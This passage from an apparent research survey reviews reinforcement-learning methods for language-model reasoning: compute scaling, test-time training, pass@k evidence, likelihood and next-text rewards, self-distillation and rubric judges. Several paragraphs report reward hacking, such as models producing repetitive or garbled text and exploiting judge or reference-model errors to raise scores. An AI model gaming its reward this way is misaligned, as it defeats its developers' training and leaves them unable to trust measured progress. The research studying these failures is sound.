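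Several changes raised the level at which performance plateaued. A larger model plateaued much higher and overtook the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute the smaller model used. Allowing about 32,000 tokens per response instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but improved the final results. Larger batches also improved the final results, as did permanently dropping any problem the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

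The software that generates responses and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities, which distorts the ratio ρ in the GRPO formula. Reducing this mismatch by using more precise numbers in the model's last layer had one of the largest effects, raising the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. But removing this fix from the finished recipe barely changed the small model's ceiling. Most of the other components also mainly affected efficiency once the recipe was complete. A measured ceiling therefore applies to a whole recipe, and one component's effect on it may disappear when the others change.

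The law applies to a fixed model and fixed training data, and it predicts success only on problems of the same kind. Khatri and colleagues saw scores on other tests rise too, but did not fit a law to how well skills transfer. Their rewards came from checkable mathematics and, in one experiment, code, so training on a judge's scores may not follow the same curve.

### Does reinforcement learning scale badly?

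Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning yields little improvement for the compute it uses. In his analysis, a trained model does somewhat better with the same number of tokens, but more of the benefit comes from its ability to make good use of far more tokens, about 30 times as many in one example. Much of the apparent gain from training therefore requires extra compute every time the model is used.

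Ord's figures come mainly from OpenAI's charts for o1. Multiplying test-time compute by 100 raised AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic scale, the reinforcement learning line is about half as steep, so matching the gain from 100 times as much test-time compute would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. A later chart, covering o1 and o3, showed a similar slope for reinforcement learning, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

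In Ord's view, the early gains were cheap only because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. If spending on reinforcement learning grows tenfold from 1% of the cost of pre-training (the stage in which a model learns to predict text), the total cost of training rises from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. If it grows tenfold from the point where the two are equal, the total rises from 2 to 11 times, a 5.5-fold increase. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was still at the cheap end, since its reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training, by Khatri and colleagues' estimate. Ord thought the leading companies were close to the expensive end by late 2025.

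Ord also offers a reason for the inefficiency. In pre-training, the model can learn from every token, whereas a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information about a response that may run to thousands of tokens.

The argument that reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute is strong, but the exact rates are less certain. OpenAI's charts cover one mathematics competition and had no numbers on their compute axes, so Ord had to infer the scale. The most extreme estimate, that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a million-fold to match one jump between GPT generations, multiplies several rough rates together. In ScaleRL's results, returns flatten even sooner than Ord's straight lines suggest if the model and data stay fixed, but a better training recipe or a larger model improves the whole curve.

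Longer reasoning doesn't explain all later progress. In the AISI study of token budgets, newer models often needed fewer tokens per solved task than older ones. Some of that improvement may come from better base models, so it isn't clear how much is due to reinforcement learning.

More fundamentally, test-time compute can produce training data. AlphaZero ran searches during training, and its network learned much of what they found. DeepSeek did something similar with R1. Partway through training, it sampled several responses to each of a large set of questions and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It then went back to the base model and trained it on these and about 200,000 other examples, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. The new model scored 78.1% on the AIME, against 74.0% for the model that generated the reasoning data. The other examples may have helped, so the comparison doesn't isolate the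 effect of the reasoning data.

Training a smaller model on R1's responses can make it much better. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* recounts a comparison between two models with 32 billion weights. The one trained on R1's responses scored 72.6% on the AIME, and the one trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. Once a large model has found good reasoning, other models can learn from it with less compute.

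This answers only part of Ord's objection. AlphaZero's network learned to choose good moves with less search, whereas a language model trained on long chains of thought learns to write long chains of thought. The mathematical examples in DeepSeek's set averaged about 6,100 tokens. The saving comes from needing fewer attempts or a smaller model, not necessarily from shorter reasoning. The approach also needs a way to keep mistakes out of the training data. DeepSeek checked responses against reference answers, using a model to compare them where a simple program could not.

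### Training on a single problem

A model can also learn from its attempts while it is still working on a problem. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes TTT-Discover, a method that applies reinforcement learning to one unsolved problem at a time. Unlike test-time reinforcement learning on majority votes, TTT-Discover requires a program that can score each attempt.

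One problem was to write faster code for a particular calculation on a graphics chip. The score was based on speed, and code that gave wrong results got zero. Another was a question Paul Erdős posed in 1955 about splitting the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size. For each k, we can count the pairs, with one number from each set, that differ by k. The question is how small the largest of these counts can be, as a fraction of n, when n is very large. The model wrote code to construct a candidate split, and a program calculated the bound that the split proved.

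Continuous scores let the model learn even from groups in which every attempt falls short of the goal. If the reward were 1 for breaking the record and 0 otherwise, every attempt in the early groups would score 0 and the model would learn nothing. With a continuous score based on speed, a slow program that runs a little faster than the others in its group gets a higher reward, so the model can learn from the difference.

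The method departs from GRPO because the aim is one outstanding solution and the average doesn't matter. It weights each solution a by

w(a) = e^(βR(a)) / mean(e^(βR))

where R is the score and β (unrelated to the β in GRPO) controls how strongly the best solutions dominate. The advantage is w − 1, apart from a penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose four solutions score 0, 1, 1 and 1.2. GRPO would give them about −1.71, +0.43, +0.43 and +0.85, so it would encourage the two ordinary solutions. With β = 10, the new rule gives −1.00, −0.57, −0.57 and +2.15, and only the best one gains. In practice the method adjusts β as it goes.

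TTT-Discover also keeps earlier solutions and starts new attempts from them. It favours solutions that have led to high scores and gives a bonus to those it has seldom started from. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and ran 50 steps of 512 attempts for each problem, which cost about $500 per problem. They compared the result with the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without training.

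| Problem | Better is | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (bound) | lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (bound) | lower | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (bound) | higher | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul code on an A100 chip (microseconds) | lower | 4,531.5 | none listed | 9,219.7 | 2,198.2 |
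| MLA decoding code on an MI300X chip, first of three machines (microseconds) | lower | 1,653.8 | none listed | 2,286.0 | 1,669.1 |

TTT-Discover set records on three of these five problems and narrowly missed them on the other two. On the TriMul task, its code ran about twice as fast as the best human entry and four times as fast as the best independent attempt. On the Erdős problem, independent sampling alone beat the earlier AI record, and TTT-Discover improved on that result.

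These gaps don't measure the value of training alone, since the independent attempts could not build on earlier solutions. OpenEvolve is a closer comparison because it reuses solutions but leaves the weights fixed. It did worse than TTT-Discover on all three mathematical problems in the table. This comparison is also imperfect, because OpenEvolve's long prompts left too little room for many responses to finish.

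The scores were concrete, but they didn't cover everything a user might want. The organisers of the chip competition reviewed the winning TriMul code and noted that it stored some values at low precision. The competition's rules allowed this, but the organisers warned that it could cause numerical problems in full-scale use.

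## Does this training add new abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

Reinforcement learning with concrete rewards mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. In some experiments, the trained model also solved problems that the original model had failed to solve in dozens or hundreds of attempts. Training can produce most of these gains by making a rare strategy common, without the model inventing a new one.

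The answer affects how far a self-improvement loop can improve a model. If training only makes solutions the model can already find more likely, the loop stops helping once those solutions are almost certain. On the restaurant problem, for example, training can raise the chance of answering $108 from 35% to almost 100%, after which the model has nothing more to learn from that problem. To improve further, the model has to extend its reach, meaning the set of problems it solves at least once in many attempts.

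### More reliable, but narrower

Comparing pass@k before and after training helps separate the two effects. If training only improves reliability, the trained model should do better at k = 1, and the base model should catch up as k grows.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Training raised pass@1, but the base models overtook the trained ones at larger k, in mathematics typically at tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In a training run the researchers did themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while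 pass@256 fell.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem 35% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 18%, and its average pass@256 is about 96%. If training raises the first rate to 95% and drops the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 47.5% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues also argued that the trained models' reasoning was already available in the base models. On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved nearly all the problems that its trained version solved. They also measured perplexity, a per-token measure that is low when a model gives a text high probability. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses matched the lower part of its range on its own responses.

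The perplexity evidence is weaker because it covers only 16 responses to each of two problems. Perplexity is also an average over the whole response, so it can barely reflect a single improbable step, even a crucial one. A step that the base model would take once in 10,000 tries raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token response by less than 1%.

Across six algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 also stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A loop that only made existing abilities more reliable could therefore still have raised pass@1 a lot.

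### What pass@k can and cannot show

With enough attempts, a model can reach a right answer by luck. GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, has four options per question, so random guessing has a 99% chance of finding the right one within 16 tries. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a lucky guess is less likely, but the chance is still not negligible over a thousand attempts.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing therefore explains little of the GSM8K result, but the AIME sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. The programming results are more convincing, because a guess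 is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

A model that fails a problem on every attempt may still be able to solve it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, calculate that a model with no successes in 1,024 attempts could still have a success rate as high as about 0.29%, using a one-sided 95% limit. At that rate, another 1,024 attempts would produce three correct responses on average. Pass@k therefore measures whether a model can solve a problem within a given number of attempts. With an astronomically large number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution.

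### Newly correct is not newly possible

Accuracy based on one answer per problem is an even weaker guide to what a model can solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The answers before training came from always choosing the most probable next token. When the researchers instead sampled 64 responses per problem from the base model, it solved all 29. Its average pass@1 on them was already 23.5%, so most did not need many attempts. The test shows that a newly correct answer can easily look like a new ability, but it gives little evidence about harder problems.

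In another experiment, some of the apparent improvement came from learning the answer format. The reward required a correct answer inside a particular marker. During a short training run, accuracy under that rule rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Longer training also improved the reasoning. After 2,000 further steps, accuracy regardless of format was 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model.

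Du and colleagues also put worked examples in the prompt. On GSM8K, this raised the base model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that the trained model scored without examples. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the examples produced only about a third of the gain that training did.

### When reach grows

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argued that training for much longer does extend the range of problems a model can solve. Cheng and colleagues report that the gains were largest where the starting model had solved few problems. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a separate report on prolonged training, found that a model with 1.5 billion weights improved by an average of 15.7% in mathematics and 22.0% on a test of following instructions. These scores measure success on a single attempt, so they can't show whether the model gained new abilities or became more reliable at existing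 ones. The starting model also formatted its answers badly on some simple tasks.

Cheng and colleagues looked for both effects with the same training method. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems, then sampled 1,024 responses to each test problem. The table shows percentage scores before and after training.

| Benchmark | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@1024 | Gemma pass@1 | Gemma pass@1024 |
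|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
| BoxNet (planning puzzles) | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

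On mathematics, pass@1 rose in all six comparisons and pass@1024 fell in five, much as Yue and colleagues had found. But the AIME has only 30 problems a year. After training, Qwen no longer solved two problems from the 2024 set and solved two new ones from the 2025 set. Three of these four changes depended on one to three correct responses out of 1,024. The fourth is better supported because the trained model solved that problem 24 times and the base model never did.

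BoxNet provides stronger evidence that training can widen the range of problems a model can solve. Qwen solved more of the puzzles both with one attempt and with 1,024, although the training included no planning puzzles. When the researchers added 5,000 programming problems to the training data, pass@1024 on BoxNet reached 67%. Gemma became less accurate on a single attempt, but the share of puzzles it solved within 1,024 attempts nearly doubled.

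### How reweighting strategies produces both results

Cheng and colleagues used a language model to label the strategy in each of 16 responses per question, for 240 questions, before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies, while the trained model used binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list, in all 16 responses.

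However, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On another programming question, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 responses used binary search.

The base model may still be able to use a strategy that doesn't appear in 16 of its responses. A strategy it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. A second batch from the base model would also contain some strategies missing from the first.

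The researchers' theory treats a response as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. In the limiting case they analyse, training keeps only the set of strategies S that the training problems support most. It preserves the base model's relative preferences within that set. If M is the set of strategies that work on a new problem, and the model always executes its chosen strategy correctly, the new success rate is

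R = π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S)

where π₀ is the probability the base model gives to a set of strategies on that problem.

Suppose a base model sometimes uses algebra and sometimes searches through cases, and training makes it use only algebra. If the base model searches in 1% of its attempts at a problem that only a search can solve, it will almost certainly succeed within 1,024 attempts, whereas the trained model never will. If the base model uses algebra in 0.01% of its attempts at a problem that only algebra can solve, it has about a 10% chance of succeeding within 1,024 attempts, whereas the trained model succeeds every time. Training has made the model less likely to solve the first problem within 1,024 attempts and more likely to solve the second, without teaching it a new strategy.

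Pass@1024 is most sensitive to problems that the model solves about once in 1,000 attempts, which barely affect average accuracy. Training can also damage more common abilities. On a CodeContests problem about summing differences, the Qwen base model was right in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After it was trained on mathematics and code, every program it wrote for that problem was too slow. On another problem, about switching on lamps, the same training raised the number of correct responses from zero to 74.

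The theory shows that reweighting is enough to explain the pattern, but it can't rule out other changes because it assumes a fixed library of strategies.

### Agents that search for information

A model that can use tools might more easily learn to solve new problems, since each attempt can bring in new information. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* using pass@(k, T), the chance of at least one success in k attempts with up to T rounds of tool use each. They trained a model with seven billion weights on 200 questions that it could research with a search tool. Their hardest test used 100 "bridge" questions, such as one asking for the nationality of a film's director, where the first search supplies the name needed for the second.

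With 64 attempts and up to five searches per attempt, the base model solved 77 bridge questions. The trained model solved 81, including five that the base model missed, but it missed one that the base model had solved. With a single attempt, the trained model was slightly less accurate, at 33.5% against 36.3%. Training usually has the opposite effect in mathematics, where it improves single-attempt accuracy but reduces the number of problems the model can solve in many attempts.

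Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, but their evidence is thin. The agent gained five questions and lost one after training. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Zhai and colleagues also attribute the improvement to reweighting. On the five gained questions, the base model had found the right first paragraph but failed to use it properly for the second search.

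The comparison with imitation is clearer. Another copy of the model learned from scripted expert solutions to the same 200 questions, and it solved only 73 bridge questions. The reinforcement-trained model solved nine that this copy missed and missed just one that the copy solved. Imitation cut the average number of different search sequences per question from 40 to 15, while the average was about 45 after reinforcement learning.

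### Help with problems the model never solves

Imitation can also widen the range of problems a model can solve if the teacher is strong and its solutions are varied. Yue and colleagues found that a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base model at every k they plotted. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get a similar benefit from far fewer teacher solutions.

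The researchers first sampled up to 256 responses to each training problem to find the problems the model rarely or never solved. A teacher model then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the researchers trained the model to imitate those solutions. Next they ran ordinary GRPO on a range of problems, including some the model could already solve, so that the groups of responses contained both successes and failures. They repeated the process three times, sampling again at the start of each round to check which problems the model could solve.

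Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models had failed 538 test problems in all 256 attempts. Of these, 226 became solvable, but 38 problems that the base models had solved at least once became unsolved, leaving 350 unsolved in total.

The starting scores are suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B had a pass@256 of 23.3% on the 2024 AIME, while the 14-billion-weight Qwen base model in Cheng and colleagues' study reached 75.9%. If responses hit the length limit before reaching an answer, some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish sooner. The experiment also doesn't separate the teacher's contribution from the effect of choosing harder problems.

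Even so, the method addresses a real obstacle. A model trained with a good checker can learn to solve harder problems without other help as long as some of its attempts succeed, because training on other problems can raise its success rate on a hard one enough for it to start learning from that problem. When every attempt fails, the model needs information from elsewhere, such as a teacher's solution or a program that scores partial progress.

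Larger runs might still produce new strategies. Cheng and colleagues trained each model on about 1.6 million rollouts, less than a third of the number used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Proving that a strategy is new would also be hard, because the rarer a strategy is in the base model, the more samples researchers need to find it.

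## Can reference answers and ordinary text supply the reward?

Reference answers and ordinary text can both supply the reward, at least for the models researchers have tried, which have about 2 to 70 billion weights. If a training question comes with a written answer, the reward can be the probability that the model gives that answer after its reasoning. Models trained this way do about as well as models trained with a program that checks answers. With ordinary text, the next words of a document serve as the answer, though there is less evidence that this works. Both approaches still depend on text from outside the model.

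### Keeping the answer and dropping the checker

A checker has to recognise a right answer however the model words it. That is manageable for a restaurant bill and much harder for a question about law or biology. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, avoid the problem with a method called VeriFree. The model writes its reasoning z for a question x. Software then removes the model's own answer, inserts the reference answer y* and calculates the probability the model gives it:

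R(z) = π(y* | x, z)

Suppose three in eight of the model's chains of thought on the restaurant problem include the appetizer. The model answers $108 with probability 90% after those chains and 2% after the others. These probabilities are the rewards, and their average over all the chains is 35%, the model's pass@1. A checker that accepted only the exact text "$108" would give the same average reward, but with more noise, because good reasoning sometimes leads to a wrong answer and bad reasoning to a right one. Zhou and colleagues prove that, when only one answer text is correct, VeriFree has the same objective as an exact-match checker and its updates vary no more than the checker's.

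The update has two parts:

∇J = E_z [R(z) (∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(y* | x, z))]

The first part makes the reasoning more probable, and the second makes the reference answer more probable after that reasoning. Both are multiplied by R, so a chain of thought that leads to $96 barely teaches the model to write $108 after it.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many fields. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas, the eight-billion-parameter model's score rose from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when it was trained with a separate verifier model. For the smallest model, the two methods scored almost the same, at 46.9% and 47.0%. A version trained without mathematics questions also improved at mathematics.

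### Longer answers

VeriFree's training questions all had answers of fewer than seven tokens. The probability of a longer answer is the product of many token probabilities, so it can be tiny even when the reasoning is good, and one unexpected synonym can sharply lower it.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. In their example, the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one chain of thought and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The product increases fivefold, while the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR then subtracts the average the model would get without reasoning, so an answer that is easy to guess from the question gets little reward. With a likelihood reward based on the product instead, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

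They also compared RLPR with ordinary RLVR, which used a rule-based checker on the same non-mathematical questions. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, three of them in mathematics.

| Starting model | Before training (%) | Rule-based checker (%) | VeriFree (%) | RLPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B-it | 19.9 | 25.3 | not tested | 26.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Inst | 35.6 | 38.5 | not tested | 42.3 |
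| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9 | 52.6 | 49.4 | 53.6 |

RLPR beat a rule-based checker with all three models, but the checker was inaccurate on general questions. Yu and colleagues had people grade responses to 50 general questions and 50 mathematical ones. Given a right and a wrong response to the same question, the checker ranked them correctly 95% of the time on mathematics but only 61% of the time on general questions (chance is 50%). When they added RLPR's reward to the checker's on mathematical training data, the TheoremQA score rose by 4 points and the Minerva score fell by 1. RLPR is therefore most useful on questions that rule-based checkers grade badly.

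Another way to handle long answers is to reward the logarithm of the reference answer's probability. If a chain of thought raises that probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, VeriFree's reward grows by about 0.0001, whereas the logarithm grows by 4.6. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model learns nothing from VeriFree if the reference answer starts with almost no probability. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also finds log-probability more practical for long answers. *GeneralThinker* (2026) introduces a log-probability reward because a verdict of right or wrong gives so little information about how good the reasoning was.

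*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called JEPO, which averages the reference answer's probability over several chains of thought and then takes the logarithm of that average. On MATH, Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights did about as well on test problems when trained with JEPO as with ordinary RLVR. On a dataset in which at least 40% of the answers were too complicated for the checker, the best approach overall was to use the checker when it accepted at least one response in a group and JEPO otherwise.

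They also trained on mathematical proofs, which can run to several paragraphs. JEPO made unseen reference proofs more probable than imitation training did. But nobody graded the models' own proofs, so this experiment can't show that the models got better at writing them.

*NOVER* (2025) goes further from mathematics, with seven datasets that include story writing, translation and questions about people's emotions. It measures the perplexity of the reference answer, adjusted for the length of the reasoning, and rewards each response by its rank within its group. The average score of a Qwen model with seven billion weights rose from 31.1% to 47.3%, while a copy trained to imitate the reference answers reached 38.9%. *NOVER* did not compare its method with a rule-based checker, and a language model graded the open-ended answers.

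### Where likelihood misleads

A likelihood reward favours one answer, although a question may have several good ones. Zhou and colleagues tested this on mathematics by giving VeriFree several equivalent forms of each answer, such as a fraction and the matching decimal. Scores rose only slightly. But equivalent forms of a number differ less than two good stories on the same theme, which may have hardly a sentence in common.

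Tang and colleagues found that ordinary RLVR made their model more accurate on the partly checkable dataset without making the reference answers more probable. The model was evidently giving correct answers in other forms, so a likelihood reward would have missed some of that progress.

The model may also learn the answer without the reasoning. JEPO includes a term that makes the reference answer more probable after any chain of thought, good or bad. In the restaurant problem, this term would push the model to write $108 even after reasoning that leaves out the appetizer. Tang and colleagues found that the term had to be weak on short mathematics answers, where they suspect it encouraged memorisation, but strong on proofs.

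*NOVER* reports that early versions of its training collapsed in two ways: the reasoning either grew into long, garbled text or shrank to almost nothing, such as a single word naming the subject of the question. The reward came from a copy of the model that had diverged from the model being trained, which exploited the copy's errors. Updating the copy regularly, rewarding shorter reasoning and giving no reward to badly formatted responses stabilised training.

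The method also did worse than imitation on questions with a false premise, such as what a character thought of a conversation they never heard. The seven-billion-weight model reached 23.4%, against 29.7% with imitation. Before training, the model rarely refused such questions, so reinforcement learning had few refusals to reward, whereas imitation trained it directly on refusals in the data.

With a fixed reference answer, the model can't change the text whose probability sets the reward. One experiment in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) used no reference answer. A program checked whether responses obeyed instructions, and those that passed earned a bonus based on their own probability. Average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, the text became repetitive and a quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Repetitive text is highly predictable,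 so the model could raise its reward by repeating itself.

### Ordinary text as the answer

Questions with written answers are much scarcer than text. In Quiet-STaR, Zelikman and colleagues rewarded thoughts that helped a model predict web text. The model writes a short thought after every token, between learned start and end markers (*Fast Quiet-STaR*, 2025). According to *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), models tend to exploit this reward by writing thoughts that repeat the word they are trying to predict.

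Their own method, RPT, uses a stricter reward. The model reads the start of a text, reasons, and then predicts what comes next. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the text exactly and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise. Many tokens are easy to guess without reasoning, so the researchers used a small model to find the uncertain positions and trained mainly on those.

The researchers took a 14-billion-weight model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's responses and trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. Before training, the model predicted the next token correctly at 41.6% of "easy" positions without reasoning, but at only 3.3% with reasoning. After training, it reached 45.1% with reasoning. On the hardest positions, accuracy rose from 20.4% without reasoning before training to 23.8% with reasoning afterward. The model's score on the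 MMLU-Pro benchmark rose from 68.9% to 71.1%.

After the same short round of RLVR, the RPT model scored 58.3% and the original 52.7% on a test of only 200 questions. These results don't show whether RPT would work on general text, or with a model that can't yet reason.

The stricter reward also penalizes reasonable predictions. "The bill comes to" might continue with "$108", "exactly" or "a total of", but RPT rewards only the continuation the writer used. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) raises this objection to the whole approach, arguing that many next words can be valid and that the reward is only a proxy for good reasoning.

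Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward the improvement in prediction instead of an exact match. If x_t is the next token, x_<t is the text before it and c is the thought, the reward is

r(c) = log p(x_t | x_<t, c) − log p̄(x_t | x_<t)

where p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts the token without a thought. Suppose a document describes the restaurant meal and the next token is "108". Without a thought, the copy gives it a probability of 5%. If a thought adds up the bill correctly and raises the probability to 60%, the reward is ln(0.60/0.05), or about 2.48. If a thought forgets the appetizer and lowers the probability to 1%, the reward is ln(0.01/0.05), or about −1.61. A token that already had a probability of 99% can earn at most 0.01, so guessable tokens take care of themselves.

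Hatamizadeh and colleagues first used RLP to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a billion tokens of academic papers, mathematics textbooks and web text, scoring one random token per document. The model's average score on mathematics and science tests rose from 30.3% to 36.0%, compared with 30.9% after ordinary next-token training on the same text. Both versions then went through the same further training, which included RLVR, and the RLP version still scored higher, with 42.5% against 39.9%.

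RLP needs far more compute per token of text than ordinary training because the model writes thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens. The researchers therefore ran another test in which ordinary training got about 35 times as much text. RLP still scored higher, 43.4% to 38.0%. They also compared RLP with RPT on the small Qwen model using equal compute, and RLP averaged 42.9% and RPT 35.7%.

RLP on 250 million tokens raised the average score of a Nemotron model with 12 billion weights from 42.8% to 61.3%. That is too little text to have taught it much science, so the model was probably making better use of what it already knew. Its score on AMC, a set of competition problems, fell from 70.6% to 57.2%. Later training closed most of the gap between the models with and without RLP, leaving them at 68.1% and 65.3%. On science questions with sampled answers, the model without RLP finished 2 points ahead.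 RLP also raised the average of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights from 60.7% to 65.0%.

The web text in these experiments consisted of question-and-answer pairs. RLP needs no checker, but part of its success may come from training on text that already resembles test questions.

### A model that sees the solution and teaches itself

A full written solution contains more information than its final answer. On-policy self-distillation, which *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) credits to a 2026 paper by Zhao and colleagues, uses this information to grade every token. One model plays two roles. As the student, it sees only the problem x and writes a response y. As the teacher, it also sees a reference solution r, which researchers call privileged information. The teacher reads the student's response token by token and gives its own probabilities for what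 should come next. Training then reduces the average gap between the two:

L = E [(1/T) Σ_t KL(q_t ‖ p_t)]

*One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) gives this formula, where T is the length of the response, p_t and q_t are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the token at position t, and KL measures how far apart they are. On the restaurant problem, the teacher has the solution, which includes the appetizer. When the student is about to calculate the tip without it, the teacher gives more probability to words that bring the appetizer in, and the student learns from that point. GRPO, by contrast, penalises every token of the response equally. The student also trains on its own responses, including the mistakes, so it learns what to do in situations it actually gets into.

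The same precision can do damage, because a teacher that has seen the solution has little uncertainty about the answer and may give low probability to words such as "wait" and "check". These words became much more common as DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason. *Rethinking Privileged Information* cites work by Kaur and colleagues (2026) in which this kind of training made reasoning models worse by suppressing verification and self-correction. Later papers try to prevent this by showing the teacher less of the solution, training only on identified errors, or giving less weight to positions where many different words would work.

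The student can also pick up the style of one solution. *One Teacher, Many Views* notes that a single complete reference determines the target at every token. If the student solves a problem by algebra and the reference uses case counting, the teacher may train the student out of using a method that was working.

Researchers disagree about what the teacher passes on. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) calls such teachers "thinking switches" in its full title, which would mean they change how the model reasons more than what it knows. Some studies replace the solution in the prompt with one for a different problem, which helps separate the effect of the solution's content from the effect of having any solution at all.

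The privileged information can be feedback from a program or another environment the model acts in, rather than a human-written solution. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) also lists a version that uses solutions chosen by the model's own majority vote, which needs no outside supervision. On the restaurant problem, that teacher would usually be given a solution that ends in $96.

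## Can rubrics and model judges supply the reward?

Rubrics and model judges can supply a useful reward for tasks with no single right answer, such as giving medical advice or writing a story. Human readers and independent tests have confirmed some of the gains. But the policy can learn to exploit the judge, sometimes within a few hundred training steps. The most robust methods still use information from outside the model, such as reference answers, expert grades or criteria that people chose.

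### From criteria to a score

A rubric breaks the question of whether a response is good into smaller questions that a judge can answer separately. Rubrics come from education. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers first used them to evaluate language models and later as training rewards. In some newer systems the criteria change along with the model.

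Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combine the judge's marks in a weighted average:

r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets criterion j and 0 if not. The criterion's weight, wⱼ, is 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if important and 0.3 if optional.

One of their training questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because rapid correction is risky. The table applies three of the seven criteria to two invented responses. Both calculate the 780 units correctly, but response A recommends 150 without explaining why, and response B recommends the full 780.

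| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
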